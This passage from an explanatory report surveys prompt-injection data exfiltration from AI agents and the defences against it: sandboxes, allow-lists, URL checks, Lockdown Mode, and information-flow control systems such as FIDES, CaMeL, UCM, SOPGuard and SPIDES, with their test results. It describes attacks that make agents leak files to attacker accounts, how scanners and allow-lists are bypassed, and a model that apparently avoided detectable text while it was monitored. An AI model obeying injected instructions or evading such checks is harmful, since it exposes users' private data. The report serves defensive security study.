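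A network sandbox enforces such limits around a running program. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to block network access by default and confine changes to the project folder. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because users no longer had to approve actions it already contained. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and checks outgoing traffic against an allow-list.

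OpenAI's Codex has similar settings. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that developers can choose which domains Codex may contact and which types of request it may make. Blocking the types that submit data would stop most web forms from sending it, but data could still leave in a web address.

Allow-lists work better for a coding agent that needs a few documentation sites than for a browser agent that compares suppliers, because the browser agent's user may not know in advance which sites it will need.

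### Silent Egress: 480 runs on one small model

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of these controls. The researchers tested an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the agent automatically fetched the page, which contained an injected instruction to send private data to the researchers' server. The researchers varied where the instruction appeared, how the agent reached the page and how the agent was to send the data, and they ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

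The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of 120 runs with clean pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the data left only through network requests and the summary looked normal, so checking the agent's answers would not have revealed the leak.

An agent can contact the server without leaking private data. The first request contained private data 96.7% of the time in the half of the runs with simpler instructions, but only 26.3% of the time in the other half. The paper gives an even lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests combined, which is impossible under its own definition. The counts of server contacts are therefore more reliable than the leak rates.

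Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one combination in which every undefended attack had succeeded, with 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the server | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking page text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 100% | 0% |
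| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Scanner for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Scanner for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allow-list gave the clearest result, because the agent tried to send data in every run and failed every time, so the protection came from the list and not from the model. The rules against suspicious addresses also blocked every attempt, but one of the words they match appears in the paper's examples of the attacker's address. The rules might do much worse against an address that whoever wrote them hadn't seen.

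The scanner results are harder to interpret. A scanner acts after the agent has tried to send something, so it shouldn't change how often the agent tries. Yet the rate of attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one scanner and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when monitoring was active, but their description of the scanner doesn't explain how the model could have detected it. The 30 runs with no attempts don't show that the scanner could have blocked one.

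The 88.1% figure is a poor guide to current products. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the researchers deliberately made the attack easy by putting the private data in the model's context and giving the agent minimal instructions. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. But in the companies' tests, many recent models obeyed very few injected instructions, which suggests that training can outweigh this effect. The allow-list result should apply more widely, because a list blocks the same request whichever model makes it. However, a more capable agent might look for another way to complete the transfer after a request fails, and the study tested only web requests.

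### Checking the destination or the content

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) tested the same Qwen model. Plainly worded instructions to leak a secret succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 88.1% in *Silent Egress*, but the test differed in several ways, including an explicit order to protect the secret.

The study covered six models. Each agent held an invented secret that it could send only to one trusted server, and its task was to summarise a page. An attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean version of the page and leaked it when it read the malicious one.

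GPT-4o resisted all 200 attacks from ten familiar types. The researchers then tried eight versions of one attack, seven of them rewritten to make the same leak seem like a normal part of the task. These succeeded against GPT-4o 40% of the time overall, and two versions succeeded every time. The success rate against Qwen rose from 10% to 62.5%, and four of the other five models also did much worse. The rate against Mistral 7B barely changed, from 26% to 27.5%.

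Rahman and Kim conclude that a defence shouldn't depend on recognising an attack or the stolen data. They compared five arrangements on an agent using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Success of rewritten attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Page text in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 32.5% |
| Separate models for reading and acting | 0% |
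| Destination allow-list | 0% |

The researchers don't rank the first three, because each figure comes from a single run and results varied between runs. SecAlign stopped a standard attack of the type it was trained on in all 20 trials, so its failure here suggests the training doesn't extend to this kind of leak.

Separating the models works because the one that reads the page has no access to the secret, which is held by another model that acts without seeing the page. This arrangement correctly summarised 9 out of 10 clean pages. The test was small, and it was favourable because the agent didn't need anything on the page to decide what to do next. A task such as carrying out the requests in an email would be harder to divide.

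The test recorded no leaks with the allow-list, which follows from how it defines a leak. An attack succeeds only if the secret goes to an untrusted server, and the list blocks every untrusted server. The list also blocks legitimate requests to servers that aren't on it, and the study did not measure how common these would be in real work.

Content scanners did worse. Rahman and Kim built one that searched outgoing requests for the secret. It reduced the success rate of attacks that changed the secret's form only from 56.7% to 50%. An improved scanner stopped all of those attacks, but a further set used forms it had not been built to recognise, and these succeeded 33.3% of the time with or without it. A scanner can still catch accidental leaks and unsophisticated attacks, but an attacker who controls the form of the data has an advantage.

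Content checks worked in some tests. A separate model that looked for instructions to disclose secrets flagged all 80 malicious pages and no clean ones, although the researchers had told it what kinds of disclosure to look for. Telling GPT-4o not to send the secret "in any form" reduced the attack's success rate from 31.9% to zero. When the researchers listed specific forbidden actions without that phrase, the rate was 48.8%, so small changes in wording could remove the protection.

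None of the 48 valid attempts against ChatGPT succeeded, although some of the same attacks had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. The researchers could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else explained the difference.

Each of these agents took only one step. An agent that continues after a blocked request might find another destination on the allow-list, and a real list may include services that strangers can also use.

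### An approved domain can serve the attacker

In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that data can leak through an allow-list, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The injected instruction was in a document the user had uploaded. Claude read confidential files in a folder the user had connected and sent one to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The allow-list permitted the transfer because Cowork must reach Anthropic's servers to work.

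The domain was legitimate, but it did not identify whose account would receive the data. The same applies to any service with many customers. Allow-listing a cloud storage company, for instance, permits connections to the user's storage and potentially to every other customer's.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic later added a filter inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only requests from the user's own session. The company now regards each allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because the entry permits everything the agent can do through that domain.

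This is consistent with the results of the two studies. Their attackers used servers outside the lists, so the lists blocked traffic to those servers. Cowork's list also worked as designed, but it checked only which server the data was going to, not which account on that server.

### Checking each web address

An address check can be more precise than a list of domains because it examines the exact page the agent wants to open. Parker describes a fixed rule in Chrome that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. If the model wrote an address containing text from the contract, that address would presumably not be a known, public one, so Chrome would refuse to open it. Parker doesn't explain how Chrome decides which addresses are known or report how many attacks the rule stops.

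Chrome's rule applies to opening pages, so an agent can still type private data into a page it has legitimately opened. Google still warns users of auto browse that an injected instruction could make it post information from their emails or documents on a public website, and that the agent could send Gmail messages to an outside service. In October 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that auto browse had expanded to paying subscribers in India on desktop and Android.

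OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains why the company's own check does not simply use a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites can forward a visitor elsewhere, so a request to an approved site may still end up at an unapproved one. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people might learn to ignore.

Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or an image, OpenAI's system looks for the exact address in the records of a web crawler, a program that collects public pages the way a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has already found is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the address is in the records, the page or image loads. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the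 conversation.

In March 2026, OpenAI described this system, called Safe Url, as a second line of defence for cases where the model obeys an attacker. If a web address would send out private information, the system either blocks the request or shows the user what it would send and asks them to confirm. The check covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, where ShadowLeak had occurred, and page visits in the now-discontinued Atlas.

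Because of the check, users may also have to approve harmless pages, such as a parcel-tracking page whose address is unique to one customer and so probably isn't in the crawler's records. OpenAI's guarantee covers only data in the address itself, not text in a form or whether the page is safe to read.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* gives the view of an outside researcher who reported this type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added its first protection that December, but some products, including the macOS and iOS apps, still lacked it for a time. The researcher calls the newer check a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak, and that OpenAI's developers have to remember to apply the check to each new feature.

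### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks more of the ways data can leave. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for large organisations, schools and healthcare providers. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts and smaller businesses.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Search results may therefore be old or incomplete. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting also disables Deep Research, Agent mode, file downloads for data analysis and network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace. ChatGPT also may not display images in ordinary replies.

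Lockdown Mode makes it harder for injected instructions to send data out, but they can still reach the model through stored pages and uploaded files and might cause a wrong answer. Willison (2026) welcomes this approach because the blocking follows fixed rules, which an attacker can't persuade a model to relax. Willison adds that the need for such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

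Lockdown Mode offers little to someone who wants to keep using a computer-use agent, because it protects ChatGPT partly by switching Agent mode off. As of late October 2026, it also did not affect Codex's network access, which has its own controls. Users of personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and might do so when a task needs the features it blocks.

Data could still leak through connected apps. For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks changes made through apps when those changes conflict with its protections. In employer-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing changes that an attacker might be able to see. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky, though private data read this way can still leave by another route.

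### Why mail and shared documents are harder

When the agent in the supplier example sends an email, it contacts the user's mail service whether the message is for a colleague or an attacker. A network filter can therefore only block both messages or allow both. Checking the web address doesn't distinguish them either, because both requests go to the mail service's legitimate address. The recipient's address is inside the message, so the control has to be in the mail service, the connector or other software that can read the request.

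An employer could let the agent write only to colleagues. This would keep the contract from an outside attacker, but the agent could no longer ask the supplier about delivery times. A list of known contacts would allow that question, but someone would have to approve the first message to every new customer.

Sharing a document changes who can open it without moving the file. The file store can check whether a new reader belongs to the organisation, as Google Drive did when it warned Comet about an outsider. An administrator could turn that warning into a block. Blocking new readers still wouldn't stop a leak through a document that outsiders can already open, because they can read whatever the agent adds to it. OpenAI therefore advises administrators in Lockdown Mode to allow changes only when they're confident that only people they trust will see the result.

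Even a message to the user can cause a leak. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can read a user's files across Microsoft 365. The injected instruction was in a file of reusable instructions that the user had uploaded. Copilot Cowork normally asks before it sends an email or a Teams message, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. When the user opened the agent's message, the user's own software contacted an outside site, which gave the attacker access to files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores.

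The attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor attributes it to the design of the connected products rather than a single bug, and recommends narrowing what employees can access. Administrators can also block downloads from SharePoint, but this would stop employees from downloading, printing or syncing the files themselves.

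## Can tracking where data came from stop a leak?

Network filters can't tell a leak from an ordinary email, and content scanners can miss private text once the agent has reworded it. Information-flow control labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, then checks the labels before each action. The labels stay with the data when the agent copies or summarises it, so the check doesn't have to recognise the text. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to browser agents and credits it to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

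### Labels and rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each type. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then the people who may read a summary of both are

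{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

If either file is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

Software outside the model then applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced it. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel, such as the recipients of an email, is allowed to read the data.

Suppose the contract's label lists the user and two colleagues. The confidentiality rule would stop the agent from emailing the contract to an attacker, even if the agent had obeyed the injected instruction. It would still let the agent follow an injected instruction to email the contract to one of the colleagues. The integrity rule would stop both emails, because the supplier's page had influenced them.

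The integrity rule can keep an agent from completing many tasks. Costa and colleagues' software can't determine which passages influenced an action, so it gives the action the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the model reads one email from a stranger, every later action counts as untrusted. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, applying the rules to an ordinary agent cut the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

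### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models and a controller, which is ordinary software, to keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch the email. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and displays it to the user. An instruction in the email could distort the summary, but it couldn't reach the privileged model, which can send mail.

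Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in the software could let untrusted text through. It also protects the agent's planned steps better than the details used in them. If the user asks the agent to send a document to the address given in an email, the quarantined model has to supply the address. An attacker who can change that address gets the document without changing the plan.

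Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds information-flow control to the two models. The planner writes a complete program before the agent reads anything, and an interpreter runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also tags the output of untrusted sources, and its policies permit or block tool calls and data transfers based on those tags.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and hides a result from the planner only if the result would make the context's label stricter. The quarantined model can also give the planner an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email, the planner receives only a yes or no on whether there is such a request. The quarantined model extracts the details, and FIDES passes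 them to the calendar without showing them to the planner.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on or against the ordinary agent under the same rules, so the benefit of hiding text was that the agent could complete more tasks. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, FIDES completed about 50%, the ordinary agent under the rules 42%, and the ordinary agent without them 84%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

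### From tool calls to screens

CaMeL and FIDES work with tools that each do one known thing, such as sending an email. A click has no such fixed effect, and a computer-use agent usually has to look at the screen before deciding what to do.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever the agent might find. A second model processed the screen and returned details such as whether a login page was open or where a button was. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

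The system kept up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. An injected instruction can't add a step to the plan, but false information on the screen can still send the agent down the wrong branch, such as one that leads to an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to apply to clicks.

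*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that lets the planner see a web page but hides the parts that outsiders wrote. UCM replaces each review or comment with a labelled placeholder. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it asks a quarantined model a question whose answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. In a test on GitLab, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one using UCM.

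The quarantined model can still return a wrong answer of the right type. If the agent uses the model to check whether a project is the one the user named, the model might return "yes" for an attacker's project, and the agent would then work on that project. UCM also doesn't track who may read private data.

### SOPGuard: one label per origin

SOPGuard, the defence proposed in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tracks only which origins data came from. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text and the page's origin in a database. When the agent produces something new, such as an average of several prices, SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to list the stored items it used, then labels the new text with all their origins.

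Before the agent writes text to a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's origin. If any of the text's origins differ from the page's, it pauses and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer. In the supplier example, typing the contract's terms into the supplier's contact form would trigger this prompt, even if the agent had summarised them first.

A simpler system could label everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited, but the user would then face many needless prompts. Asking the model which origins the text came from is more precise. The researchers scored its answers by dividing the number of origins in both the predicted and correct sets by the number in either, so a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse. But the model assigning the labels has also read the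 attacker's text. Attacks designed to corrupt the labels raised the leak rate only slightly in a test of 100 cases, though the researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

With SOPGuard installed, BrowserOS had no violations on SOPBench. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and there was no statistically detectable change in how many the agent completed. However, the paper doesn't count user-approved transfers as violations, so the zero excludes any leaks that an inattentive user would let through.

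### SPIDES: labels within a page

A shop's page may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card, all with the same origin. SPIDES, published in October 2026 by researchers from Microsoft and other institutions, labels these parts separately. It works as follows:

1. The user lists the sites they trust, which must include every site where they have an account.
2. Developers of those sites label parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted, and specify whether everyone may read them or only the user and certain origins. SPIDES treats all content from other sites as untrusted and public.
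3. The agent's context starts out as trusted and public. SPIDES replaces any text that would make this label stricter with a variable.
4. The agent can send a variable to a quarantined model, put it into a form without reading it, or reveal its contents. Revealing it makes the context's label stricter, and the label never loosens again during the task.

SPIDES adapts the two rules from FIDES. Trusted Action requires that neither the agent's context nor the details of its action contain untrusted information. Permitted Flow requires that the receiving origin be allowed to read everything that may be in the action, both what the agent has seen and what it has inserted as variables. If *o* is the receiving origin, the rule is

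*o* ∈ readers of the context ∩ readers of the inserted variables.

Which rule applies depends on what the action could do.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading a page or listing tabs | Always allowed |
| Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted site | Trusted Action |
| The same actions on an untrusted site | Either rule is enough |
| Filling in a form or selecting an option without submitting, on any site | Either rule is enough |
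| Running code in a page | Always blocked |

If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. The stricter test applies to trusted sites because the user may be logged in there, so a click could spend money or delete an account. SPIDES assumes the user has no account on an untrusted site, so the main danger there is that the agent sends private data.

When a transfer has to satisfy only one of the two rules, SPIDES lets the agent send private data to a new recipient as long as no untrusted text has influenced the transfer. The reasoning is that the transfer must then come from the user's request. Without this exception, an agent asked to enter the user's address on an unfamiliar site would always have to stop.

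### A saved card and an untrusted review

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page selling earbuds for £79. The product name and price are trusted and public. A customer's review, which contains an injected instruction, is untrusted. The saved card details are trusted, but only the user and the shop may read them. At first the agent sees the name and price, with variables in place of the review and the card details.

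Suppose the agent reveals the card details. The context is still trusted, but now only the user and the shop are permitted to read it. If the agent then reveals the review, the context also becomes untrusted, which changes the results of applying the rules.

| Action | Before reading the review | After reading the review |
|---|---|---|
| Type the card details into the shop's payment form | Allowed | Allowed, because the shop may read them |
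| Click "Buy" at the shop | Allowed | User must approve |
| Type the card details into a form on another site | Allowed, because nothing untrusted has influenced the agent | User must approve |

After the agent has read the review, an injected instruction can't make it buy anything or send the card details to another site without the user's approval. But the table also shows that a permitted-reader label doesn't prevent every leak. Before reading the review, the agent could type the card details into another site's form by mistake, and SPIDES would treat this as what the user wanted.

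If the user only wants to know what customers think, the agent doesn't have to reveal the review. It can ask the quarantined model for a summary and have SPIDES display the result. The summary may be misleading, but the agent's own context remains trusted, so the agent can still click "Buy".

### A test with captured models

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The user trusts 16 of the sites, and the researchers labelled every element on them. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between origins, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to leak data and half to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The attacks come from attackers' own sites, posts on trusted sites and frames such as advertisements.

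The researchers assumed that an attacker controls anything a model produces after reading untrusted text. Whenever an injected instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with a fixed sequence that would achieve the attacker's goal. For six attacks that supplied false data instead of an instruction, the researchers used the model's real output. The attack success rates therefore mostly measure what the surrounding software lets a model do once an attacker controls it, rather than how often these models obey injected instructions.

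The researchers ran everything five times with each of five models. The table combines the paper's separate results for different types of attack and task.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SOPGuard | Attack success, UCM | Attack success, SPIDES | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 6.4% | 0% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
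| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 6.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 5.4% | 0% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 4.6% | 0% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 6.1% | 0% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

All successful attacks on UCM used false data. UCM keeps instructions away from the planner, but it doesn't mark the quarantined model's answers as untrusted. SPIDES keeps the untrusted label on such answers. Zverev is a lead author of both papers, so the team comparing the two systems had first-hand knowledge of UCM.

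With SPIDES, the GPT models and Sonnet 5 completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks. The two Opus models did slightly or clearly better with it. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some of their responses to documents containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the documents from the main model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model.

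SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers also tested the other defences with enough added approval requests to match SPIDES's guarantees. In that comparison, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM when the user would answer at most eight requests.

### Why SOPGuard scored zero and then 73%

SOPGuard had no violations in its own paper, but attacks succeeded against it 53.2% to 73.2% of the time on MicroNet. Much of the difference comes from which attacks each benchmark includes. SOPBench tests only leaks from one origin to another, which is what SOPGuard checks for. On MicroNet, 17 of the 56 attacks are leaks of this kind. The others leak data within one origin or make the agent take an unauthorised action, such as a purchase, that may involve no private data.

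In one of MicroNet's attacks, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into the user's public profile on the same network. SOPGuard allowed this because the data never left the origin, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time. Even if the agent had read the message, it could have typed the address into the profile but not saved the change, because saving takes a click that requires a trusted context.

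SOPGuard can also ask for approval when a data transfer is harmless. In an ordinary MicroNet task, the agent carries a product's name from one site to another to compare a discount with the regular price. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES completed 21 of them without asking.

The type of attack can't fully explain the 73.2% success rate with Sonnet 5. The 39 attacks outside SOPGuard's scope make up only 69.6% of the total, so even if all of them succeeded, some leaks between origins must have got through too. This may be partly because MicroNet assumes a much stronger attacker than SOPBench, whose attacks had to persuade a real model.

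Each defence scored zero on a benchmark built by its own team. SPIDES's result is more informative because its benchmark covers more types of attack, but it comes from a small imitation of the web where every label is correct.

### When a site forgets a label

SPIDES depends on websites to label their own content, much as ceLLMate depends on them to describe their actions. Zverev and colleagues compare these labels to the accessibility information many sites already provide. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, so the initial work is modest, but the labels have to stay correct whenever a site changes.

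Mistakes in labelling or in the list of trusted sites can leave users unprotected without any warning. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an unlabelled element as trusted and public. If a shop on the trusted list adds a section for customers' questions and forgets to label it, the agent will read strangers' text as though the shop had written it. If the user has an account on a site but leaves the site off the trusted list, SPIDES treats their private data there as public.

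Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of one such mistake on UCM. When they left a single untrusted element visible, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%. The test measured how Claude Sonnet 4 actually behaved with a system prompt that warned about malicious content. Under MicroNet's assumptions, an attacker whose text reached the model this way would control it completely.

If a site doesn't label the elements of its pages, a model could do it. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of each page with the text removed, so that injected instructions couldn't influence the labels. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements that people had labeled on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. For SPIDES, a model would also have to work out which elements are private and which sites may read them.

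### Approvals and recipients

SPIDES's zero also depends on the simulated user in the attack tests, who refused every request that the attacker had influenced. Real people are far less reliable, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code showed. Some attacks on SPIDES would fail even with a careless user, because the injected instruction stays hidden from the main model. But agents revealed hidden text an average of 1.1 to 2.7 times per task, depending on the model, and when that text is untrusted, the user's judgement is the last defence.

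The labels identify permitted readers by origin, which is too coarse for mail and other services where users write to one another. Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward a private message, and the agent has read both. Permitted Flow lets the agent type the private message into a new email, since the text stays on the mail site whoever the recipient is. Clicking "Send" requires Trusted Action, so SPIDES prompts the user. This can stop the mail-to-mail leak that SOPGuard misses, but the user would have to notice the wrong address, and SPIDES would show the same prompt for a legitimate reply.

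SPIDES also assumes that typing has no effect until the user submits something, which is false for an online document that saves every keystroke. If outsiders can already open the document, an agent that has read an injected instruction could leak private data from the same site by typing it there, without a click or an approval.

An agent that sends mail through a connector avoids part of the problem, because the recipient's address is a separate field in the tool call. FIDES can check whether that address belongs to someone allowed to read the data, whereas SPIDES can check only the mail site's origin.
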